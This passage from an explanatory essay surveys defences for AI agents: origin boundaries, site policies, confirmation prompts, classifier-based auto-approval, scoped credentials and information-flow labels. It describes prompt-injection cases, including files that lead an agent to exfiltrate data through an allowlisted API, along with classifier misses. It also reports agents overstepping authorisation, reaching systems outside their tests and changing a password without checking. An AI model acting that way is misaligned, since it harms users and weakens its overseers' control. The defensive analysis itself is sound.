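| Separate lists of sources and targets | 7 | 3 |
| A separate decision for each pair | 4 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from leaving out the other 16 accounts. Even a single set does this, as long as it limits reading as well as writing. Splitting the set helps mainly by making mail read-only, so the agent can't email the user's data to a stranger.

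Separate lists still allow three unneeded flows. These are the indirect routes described earlier, and data could follow them in stages even if the boundary permitted only the four needed flows. Deciding separately about every pair would therefore make an attack less direct but wouldn't rule it out. It would also take twelve decisions, while two lists take at most eight.

Origin sets don't limit what the agent does once it is on a site. The agent needs write access to the airline's site to change the flight, and the same access would let it cancel the booking or buy a second ticket. A finer boundary has to distinguish between actions on the same site.

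### Policies written by websites

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose a browser extension that draws this finer boundary. They begin with the problem that a click at one point on the screen might open an email and a click there a moment later might delete it, which makes a rule about clicks nearly useless. Blocking the agent's command for opening a page didn't work either. When they tried this to keep an agent off the news site Hacker News, it turned to a search engine to look for another route.

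CELLMATE checks the requests the browser sends to a website's server. Placing an order on Amazon sends a particular kind of request, whatever the agent clicked. The website's developers publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that matches such requests to actions like "view cart" or "place order". They also publish policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for less than $50. A language model first identifies the websites the task needs. For each one, it chooses the smallest set of published policies that is sufficient for the task and fills in details such as the $50 limit. The model receives only the user's request and the policies, so a web page can't influence its choice. The user can correct the selection before the agent starts. If an instruction in a product review later tricks the agent into trying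 to buy a television, the extension blocks the order because the total exceeds $50.

A boundary between whole compartments doesn't provide this kind of check on amounts. But an attacker could still have the agent place two orders of $49 each, because CELLMATE doesn't yet keep track of earlier actions. It also doesn't control what data passes between permitted actions. If a task needs both mail and a shop, the policies can limit what the agent does in each, but not which parts of an email it copies into the shop's forms.

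Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct choice of websites | 93–100% |
| Correct choice of policies | 94–100% |
| The same, with extra guidance about the type of site | 96–100% |
| Added running time on GitLab, 100 to 300 sitemap entries | 7.2–15% |
| Added memory | About 25 MB |

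The resource overhead is modest, but the test covered only 11 page visits on one site. A policy set that omits something the task needs will make the task fail, and one that includes too much adds exposure. Both problems occurred. Errors would also be more likely in tasks that involve several sites. If the model had an independent 97% chance of choosing correctly for each site, it would get all three sites in a task right about 91% of the time.

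Meng and colleagues don't report how many tasks an agent completed under these policies. They also require the user to say which website to use, so CELLMATE rejects a request such as "purchase a coffee maker". People often make requests without naming a website. In Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, a user with a high electricity bill asks the agent to check "our utility portal" and past statements in her email. She means two particular sites but names neither company. CELLMATE would reject her request and the request to move the flight for the same reason.

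The biggest obstacle may be getting websites to write the policies. Meng and colleagues compare the work to documenting a programming interface, and argue that protecting their users gives developers a good reason to do it. For the tests, however, they wrote the policies themselves. If a sitemap omits an action, CELLMATE leaves that action as unprotected as it is today. The researchers doubt that websites will soon offer agents special interfaces instead, and point out that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Sitemaps require less work from a website, but the same doubt applies to them. Site Isolation, by contrast, spread quickly partly because most website developers didn't have to do anything.

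*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding what an agent may reach before its task starts, instead of relying on each website. In the proposed operating system, an agent can't start until it has a manifest that lists the network domains, files, tools and outputs it will need. The system then builds an environment in which the agent can't do anything else. If the manifest didn't list a network connection, the agent would have no command for opening one.

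Such a boundary would be very firm, but only as good as the manifest. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted source. That assumption doesn't explain how the source would determine that moving a flight involves an old email. If the manifest left out mail, the agent couldn't add it halfway through the task.

### Asking the user at each crossing

SOPGuard, a mechanism by Wang and colleagues, forbids an agent from writing data from one origin into another unless the user agrees. It applies this rule to every task, so nobody has to predict what a task requires or write policies for particular sites.

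They first built a test called SOPBench to measure how often agents break this rule. An agent handles private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then does an unrelated job on another, such as posting a comment on Reddit. The second page contains a planted instruction to reveal the private information. All five browsers they tested leaked data. With BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, the simpler attacks succeeded in 3% of attempts to get personnel data posted on Reddit. When the attacker's page was a Google form, these attacks succeeded every time for nine of the ten kinds of private data.

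Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a private page appeared in a frame inside another page, and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary into a text box on the outer page, it wrote private data there every time. Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the two pages were separate and contained no planted instructions. Chrome's full design could prevent the leak from the framed page by withholding the frame from the model, without asking the user anything.

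SOPGuard must track where data came from even after the agent has changed it. If the agent reads a column of figures on one site and calculates the average, the average should keep that site's label. To assign labels, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier data it used. Labeling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited would be simpler, but the user would then get warnings about text unrelated to those sites. With two stronger models, the labels closely matched those chosen by people, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 with up to ten origins. Attacks designed to make the model drop a label succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones, though Wang and colleagues accept that better attacks may exist.

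SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, with a small delay and no significant loss of utility. On one set of tests, BrowserOS with OpenAI's o3 model scored 53.4% without SOPGuard and 52.8% with it.

These scores may not reflect performance on the tasks that pessimists worry about, which require an agent to carry data from one origin to another. Wang and colleagues don't report whether any of their tests required this. In 100 of the tasks, the agent visited harmless pages from different origins, and it completed all of them with and without SOPGuard. But an agent can visit two sites without taking anything from the first to the second. If none of the tasks needed such a transfer, the results show only that SOPGuard doesn't interfere with single-site work. CELLMATE's tests have a similar weakness, because each policy task used one website and the researchers created multi-site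 requests by joining single-site tasks together.

Under SOPGuard, moving the flight could trigger up to four confirmation prompts, one for each flow the task needs. Prompts are rare when an agent works on one site and most frequent when it carries data between sites. Each prompt names the two origins but not the data, so the user would see the same prompt whether the agent was about to give the airline her booking reference or the whole email.

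The violation rate of zero also depends on how Wang and colleagues define a violation. They treat any transfer the user approves as manual, like copying and pasting, so it doesn't count. Whether SOPGuard would protect people in practice depends on how carefully they read the warnings.

### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

Claude Code provides the best evidence on how people treat such warnings. Users approved about 93% of its permission prompts in the figures given earlier, and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

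In a more informative experiment, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made things worse, but most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Asking less often, as SOPGuard would, may therefore not be enough.

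The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a different product setting. But the result is too lopsided to dismiss.

Many users have turned off the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Prompting users too often can therefore leave an agent with more access than it would have had with fewer prompts.

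Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model approve or block the agent's riskier actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. The second model, a classifier, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Like Chrome's critic, it doesn't see the material the agent has read. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick filter checks every risky action, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

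In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

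The misses show why drawing a boundary for each task is hard. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of changes to shared code. When the agent tried to overwrite the code's history, the classifier treated that request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

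Hiding the user's messages from the classifier made it miss fewer dangerous actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A user's request is ambiguous evidence of what they want, but there is no better evidence.

In the experiment with paid testers, a newer version of the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only six that it had let through, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. Auto mode stops dangerous commands more reliably than a typical person clicking through prompts. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

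### Permission by designation

Ordinary software can let a user grant permission without a separate prompt. Suppose a text editor has no access to the user's files. When she clicks "Open", the operating system lists her files in a window that the editor can't read or control. She picks a file, and the system gives the editor access to only that file. She had to pick the file anyway, so granting permission takes no extra effort.

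This approach is called permission by designation. Ka-Ping Yee proposed it for computer security well before the current agents, as did Franziska Roesner and others in 2012. Roesner later co-wrote the Washington study of agentic browsers. The same act by the user determines both which flows the task needs and which flows the boundary permits, so the two match. Copying and pasting between websites works in much the same way, because the user chooses the data, the source and the destination.

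Delegation weakens the arrangement because the user asks for a result and the agent decides which email, booking and calendar entry she means. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The user would have picked the right job from a list. But if she had to click on every email and booking the agent used, she would be doing much of the work she wanted to hand over.

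In most of the designs, users still designate some of what the agent may reach. CELLMATE's users name the website, and Chrome's users can share a page with the agent. Claude Cowork leaves more of the choice to the user, who picks the agent's folder, but the agent chooses what to open inside it. If she keeps her tax returns in the same folder as the invoices she wants sorted, the agent can read both. She can avoid this by first copying the invoices into a new folder, a kind of chore familiar to Qubes users.

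It might be better to show the user a plan than a long series of actions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many of the plans as poor ways to do the job rather than as unsafe, but they do seem to read them. If the plan for moving the flight listed the accounts the agent would read and those it would change, the user could correct what the agent may reach in one decision. The agent would still have to ask her again if the airline's site sent it somewhere the plan hadn't mentioned.

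## Permissions that are wider than the task

Suppose the user approves a plan for moving her flight that lists exactly the accounts the agent needs. The agent still has to get into her airline account, and if it uses her logged-in session, it can usually do anything there that she can. A boundary can keep the agent away from her bank, but on the airline's site, the agent's permissions can be only as narrow as the airline allows.

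### The size of a permission

Rutkowska met this problem in 2014 when she considered how to protect a Twitter account on Qubes OS. She didn't think giving Twitter its own qube was the best strategy, because people used the same website for daily reading and posting and for administering their accounts. Daily use exposed the browser to pictures, videos and links from strangers, and an attacker who took over the browser would get the administrative powers too. She compared this to doing everyday work on a computer while logged in as its administrator. A separate qube would have protected her other data, but the Twitter session would still have had administrative powers over the account.

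She worked around this by posting through a separate app, TweetDeck, whose access she could revoke from the website. She kept the website and its password in a qube that she used only for administration. This was slightly less convenient, because TweetDeck relied on the website for some features, such as the list of followers. Qubes could not split the site into a part for daily posting and a part for administration, each with its own passphrase, so she wished that Twitter would do it.

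Agents often get permissions at least as wide. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people who share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own user accounts. Developers also give agents API keys, which are codes that let programs access a service. According to NIST, these keys provide broad access and can't limit an agent to particular actions.

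The earlier accounting of flows also works for actions. Let N be the actions a task needs and P the actions the agent's permissions allow. Whoever sets the boundary has to build P from the bundles of permissions a service offers. Suppose an airline account allows eight actions: viewing a booking, changing it, cancelling it, buying a ticket, viewing passport details, spending air miles, changing the contact address and changing the password. To move a flight, the agent needs only the first two.

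| What the airline offers | Actions allowed | Allowed but not needed | Needed but not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full login | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| View bookings and passport details | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| View, change and cancel bookings | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate permission for each action | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the airline offers only a full login, the user has to either give the agent access to six actions it doesn't need or move the flight herself. Even the permission in the last row, to change bookings, may be too wide, because it could cover every trip she has booked.

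### An allowed destination is a set of allowed actions

Network boundaries can also allow more than a task needs. They often rely on an allowlist, a list of the addresses that a program may contact. The allowlist for Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Someone outside the company then reported a way to get data out. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them by uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because the destination was allowed, so the files got out even though the virtual machine worked as intended.

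Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but allowing its own domain also allowed uploads to anybody's account there. To fix this, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued to that session, so an upload with an attacker's key now fails. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach Anthropic's servers.

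This repair removed an unneeded action from P, probably without taking away anything users wanted. But Anthropic runs both the agent and the service, so it could issue the token and knew which requests should carry it. A company that lets an agent use an outside file-sharing service would need a way to tell its own account there from a stranger's, and would need one for every service on its list.

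Overly wide permissions also help explain why the phishing exercise described earlier succeeded. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in nearly every run, and it could read them because it was working on the employee's computer with access to their files. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have carried out the same script, so a model with better judgement wouldn't obviously prevent this.

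After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Stopping leaks through permitted channels has been a known problem for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who wants to use someone else's program without letting it pass his data to the program's owner. A simple rule would forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson called this total isolation "quite impractical".

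Some channels that can leak data have a legitimate purpose. For example, the program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode the customer's data in it. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To close the channel completely, he proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into it. The customer would work out the bill, and the service could reject the job, much as a supplier can reject a purchase order.

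Anthropic's fix does part of what Lampson proposed, because the session token determines which account receives an upload, but the agent still chooses the contents. Going further would be hard in many tasks. An agent that writes emails, for example, is of little use if the user has to dictate every word.

Restricting the form of a message is more practical. A booking reference of six letters and digits can carry at most log₂(36⁶) bits, or about 31. A 16-digit card number can take about 53 bits, so an attacker would need at least two booking references to send one out. A comment box that accepts 500 characters has room for about 30 card numbers in plain digits.

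Lampson's other rule is harder to apply to agents. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. An agent that rebooks a flight has to call the airline's systems, which the user can't confine.

Rutkowska was even more doubtful about preventing data leaks, which she thought was "mostly impractical" in general, and she warned readers not to rely on the Qubes firewall for it. Her own mail qube, for example, may contact only one server, but that server will forward a message to almost anyone. She wanted the firewall to catch mistakes, such as opening a browser in the mail qube, and to give her a reliable place to log traffic.

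### Why Google needed less cooperation

Google could strengthen Chrome's isolation without the consent of most websites because the browser enforces the same-origin policy on the user's computer. Google also never had to divide up a logged-in session's permissions. Site Isolation keeps other sites away from a bank's page, but that page can still do everything the bank allows a logged-in customer to do.

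An agent needs separate permissions for different actions within a service, a division that Chrome could ignore. The service's servers decide what a session may do, so if a user wants to give an agent permission to change a flight but not cancel one, the airline normally has to create that permission. Twitter users who wanted a separate administrative login likewise depended on Twitter to create it.

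People who don't run a service can sometimes narrow the permissions it grants. Anthropic's git proxy limits uploads to one branch, and CELLMATE can block an Amazon order above a set price. Both require rules written for the particular tool or site. Writing them for git is worthwhile because so many programmers use it, but each airline's booking system would need its own rules, and a redesign could stop them from working.

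### What services and standards bodies offer in 2026

Many services support OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without sharing her password. The program receives a token whose scopes define what it may do. NIST reports that these scopes are often coarse and fixed in advance. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request much narrower permissions.

Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a fictional employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant to get her access to a dashboard before a customer review. The assistant shows her what it will submit. After she confirms, it may submit one request for permission to view that dashboard. It can't ask for editing rights or another dashboard without a new confirmation, and its authority expires if unused. An airline could offer the same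 kind of permission for moving one booking to another day.

Other remedies limit different things, and it is easy to mistake them for narrower permissions:

| Remedy | What it limits |
|---|---|
| A token that expires quickly | How long a thief can use it |
| A token tied to one machine | Where a thief can use it |
| A proxy that adds the credential to each request | Whether the agent can leak the credential |
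| A separate account for the agent | What the agent can do, if the account has fewer permissions than the user's |
| A permission for one action on one item | What the agent can do |

Only the last two reduce P while the agent is working. Much official guidance concerns credential theft, which is a different problem. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes new guidelines from NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA on matters such as token lifetimes and the reuse of stolen tokens. NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Better token protection could prevent such an attack, but a misled agent can still do damage with a token it was legitimately given.

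Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a proxy is a confused deputy if it adds a credential to any request an agent makes. He thinks a proxy concentrates authority and needs its own restrictions, including a list of allowed destinations.

Thakker recommends that every agent have its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the service should allow only what both may do. In the notation used here:

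P = P(agent) ∩ P(user)

Suppose an engineer may read, propose, apply and delete changes to a company's servers, while the agent may only read and propose. The agent can do both when working for her, but it can only read when working for a trainee who may only read. Thakker would let such an agent propose a change, but the change would go through the same review as one written by a person. This resembles the split Rutkowska wanted from Twitter, and a company can make it for systems it controls.

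A business can also create an account for an agent that sorts support tickets, with permission to read the queue and to change only labels and routing, but a consumer usually can't create a limited account at her airline. NIST says that standards bodies are working on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user, but that the work is at an early stage. It expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

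Anthropic is undecided about how far to separate an agent's access from its user's. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's own access. For agents that work across several companies' products, Anthropic thinks the answer may be to combine a separate identity with permissions inherited from the user.

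NIST's work on the question is also unfinished. A February 2026 concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, says standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this kind of project. In October, NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They call for each agent to have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to publish a practical guide with example systems, although NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, still asks for comments on the project's scope. (SI stands for "super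 intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.)

### What narrower permissions would leave unsolved

Narrow permissions require more decisions. If the flight task involves four accounts with eight possible actions each, someone has to decide about 32 actions instead of four accounts. Asking the user about each one would bring back the approval fatigue seen in Claude Code, which Galluzzo also warns about. A model could decide for the user, but it would make some of the mistakes described in the previous section.

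Permissions also can't determine whether an allowed action makes sense at a particular moment. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers and finds this gap in several kinds of defence. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a sentence stating what Claude Code was authorised to do, and its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission for each of those actions. Narrower permissions would have blocked some of them, but only if someone had known beforehand that the task didn't require those actions.

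Agents sometimes pursue a task in ways that nobody foresaw. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached systems outside the tests. Permissions that an agent doesn't need for its task are therefore a risk even without an attacker.

Rashidi also describes a system called PORTICO, which withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it. In the flight example, the agent could lose access to the user's mail once it had found the booking reference. This would shorten the time in which the agent could misuse the permission, though it wouldn't make the permission narrower.

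It is hard to say how much safety access control systems would add to a good sandbox, because none of the five isolation papers or six access control papers in Rashidi's review compared its method with the other kind on a shared benchmark.

### Standard tools held, and custom ones failed

Anthropic's experience also gives optimists some support. The company says the standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable, including the software that runs virtual machines and the filters that limit what a program can request from the operating system. But Anthropic itself built the proxy that let files leave through an approved domain.

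Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In each case, Claude Code processed part of the project too early, and Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the program wait for the user's answer. Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of custom components, because attackers have tested the standard ones for much longer.

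This is one company's account of its own products, which may have flaws that nobody has reported. Still, it suggests that developers can isolate agents with the same sort of tools that already protect cloud services, instead of inventing new ones, and fix faults in their own additions as Google fixed faults in Chrome.

The proxy's failure also partly supports the pessimists' view. Cowork couldn't have worked in a completely sealed virtual machine because it needs to communicate with the outside. Standard tools couldn't distinguish acceptable communication from unacceptable communication, so Anthropic had to build the proxy. Custom parts will probably remain the weak ones as long as each product needs its own set of openings.

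Strong isolation can also prevent an employer's security staff from monitoring an agent, as Cowork's virtual machine does. The person using the agent may never notice this problem.

Anthropic offers event logs instead of live monitoring, but these may not reveal much when an agent misuses a permission it has. Anthropic says that if hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. If the agent used a person's login, the log may not even show that an agent was involved. Giving the agent a separate identity would solve that second problem, and Thakker wants logs to record both the agent and the person it was working for. Security staff would then know that the agent had uploaded a file on a user's behalf, but they would still have to find out whether the user wanted the upload.

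## Tracking data instead of blocking it, and the tasks lost

The permissions described so far mostly stay the same whatever an agent reads. An agent allowed to send email can do so just after opening a stranger's message, when it is most likely to be following someone else's instructions. Information-flow control lets the agent read widely but restricts what it may then do with the data, depending on what it has read. Researchers hope this will protect users without giving up tasks that involve several accounts. SOPGuard is a simple version that asks the user before an agent writes one website's data into another.

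### Labels and checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. The label records who may read the data and whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of all its inputs. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Likewise, a summary of a trusted calendar entry and an untrusted email is untrusted.

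A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the system gives the output the combined label of the whole context. Ordinary code then checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for this check. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. The code compares labels and doesn't interpret text, so the wording of an email can't change the result of the check.

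In the flight example, separate lists of sources and targets permitted seven flows, three more than the task needed. A system that labels data with its origin can block those three. It would let only the airline's data into the calendar and the card's payment service, and refuse data from the user's mail. Because a label stays with the data, the system would also refuse mail data sent to the card through the airline.

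But the airline works out the amount due from the booking reference, which came from the mail. In Costa and colleagues' system, a tool's result inherits the labels of whatever the agent sent to the tool, so the amount due would carry the mail's label and the check would block a payment the task needs. Somebody has to write an exception that removes the label from the airline's reply. Engineers call such an exception declassification when it relaxes secrecy and endorsement when it raises trust.

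Labels also can't show whether a booking reference is the right one. The system has to let data pass from the user's email to the airline, so a stranger could send an email that imitates the airline and contains the reference for another of the user's trips. The agent would then move the wrong flight. A system could refuse to change a booking based on an untrusted email, but then the agent couldn't move the right flight either. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the system could accept only the airline's real emails. That wouldn't help with a task that depends on information from a stranger.

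### Multilevel security and label creep

Labels of this kind come from a third precedent, the multilevel security that computer scientists developed for military systems in the 1970s. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) summarises its main rules. Under David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, sensitive data must not flow to a destination that lacks the authority to receive it. Kenneth Biba's model stops low-trust data from influencing actions that need more trustworthy input. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described a general form, in which every value belongs to a class and the order of the classes determines where data may move. Her classes form a lattice, so any two have a single least restrictive class that covers both. For example, combining secret, trusted data with public, untrusted data produces data that is secret and untrusted.

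Under these rules, the more a program reads, the less it may be allowed to do. Once it has read a secret file, for example, it can no longer write to a public one. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, known as label creep, in agents. To see how fast it can build up, suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in one context, and one of them, at a random point, returns confidential data. On average, 10.5 of the 20 calls will carry the confidential label. If four of the calls return confidential data, the average rises to 16.8.

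Multilevel security is a closer comparison for agents under information-flow control than Chrome or Qubes OS. A website's process or a qube normally keeps the same permissions throughout a job. Such an agent starts with broad permissions and loses them as it reads data into its context, which it has to do to find out what to do next.

The comparison is weaker for assigning labels, because nobody classifies the emails in a private inbox the way military staff classify documents. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They decided which data was untrusted by looking at which fields the benchmark's attacks targeted, but nobody has a list of targeted fields outside a benchmark.

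Engineers can slow label creep by dividing the work among several agents. Gregory and colleagues simulated this with 20-call tasks, without using a language model. An agent that had received sensitive data kept the sensitive label permanently, and the researchers measured the share of calls that carried it. Using more agents lowered that share because each agent saw less. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also helped. However, adding agents quickly increases the number of connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190.

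Label creep persisted even when every agent could pass data directly to the agent that needed it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need declassification as well as good design. Their measure isn't a failure rate, because a policy may still allow a call that carries the sensitive label.

*APPA* (2026) describes a system that opens untrusted material in a separate run of the agent and passes back only an answer in a fixed form. The main run can continue working because its label doesn't change. Qubes users open suspicious attachments in disposable qubes for much the same reason. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

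### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, it works like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task.
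2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees the results.
3. When the program needs to find something in a text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools, and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

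A simplified program for moving the flight might look like this:

```
meeting = calendar.find("meeting moved to Friday")
email   = mail.search("flight booking")
ref     = second_model("find the booking reference", email)
flight  = airline.last_arrival_before(meeting.start)
airline.change(ref, flight)
```

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to cancel all the user's bookings. The second model may be fooled, but it can't cancel anything, and the program has no step for cancelling bookings. At worst, the model can return a wrong booking reference. A policy could reduce that risk by accepting a reference only from an email that really came from the airline.

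The planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format when the output arrives. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers must therefore add the exact output format to each tool's description, as Debenedetti and colleagues also had to do in their tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools, so it adds engineering work but doesn't limit what the user can do.

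### FIDES's hidden variables

In Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete plan. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. Trusted data stays visible, so the model can still use it to decide what to do.

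The planning model sometimes needs to know something about the hidden data. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the emails and answer only yes or no. The planning model is allowed to see this answer because one bit leaves very little room for a hostile instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting details into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar without seeing its contents.

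The tests on AgentDojo didn't include these restricted answers, because Costa and colleagues found that most of the tasks didn't need them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Environment | Ordinary agent without checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
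| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. In separate runs with attacks, the checks prevented every real injection.

Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for GPT-4o. Some of the loss came from the model, which mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that tightened the context's label. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. With the checks switched off, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of an ordinary agent. Better models can therefore recover much of the utility lost by hiding data.

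They can't recover tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the check blocks the payment, as its designers intended.

The scores can also be too high. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model could see only details such as amounts and dates. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success.

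Girrens and Wang built a system called SPA, which, like CaMeL, writes a complete plan. SPA checks the labels before running any of the plan. They tested it with and without these checks, which shows more directly how the checks affected task completion. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks but only 29.0% with them. On a longer version, in which later requests use earlier results, the checks lowered its completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks also reduced the attack success rate to zero on the original benchmark and 0.2% on the longer version.

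One of their examples shows why tasks are lost. On Monday, a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday she asks it to pay. An attacker who has changed the account number on the invoice doesn't need to hide any instruction, because the agent will follow the user's plan and send the money to the wrong account. A strict integrity rule prevents this by blocking payments to any account number from an untrusted document, which also blocks payment of honest invoices.

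This supports the pessimists' premise that a boundary can't reliably separate the flows a task needs from those an attacker wants. Labels show where the account number came from, but not whether it is correct. A company could compare the number with a list of its known suppliers, but someone would have to maintain the list, and a new supplier wouldn't be on it.

### Tasks that need a new plan

Planning every step in advance works badly when the agent discovers the next step along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks that all require the agent to change its plan. The tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo. They also include useful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The site may then email a one-time code that the agent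 has to find and enter.

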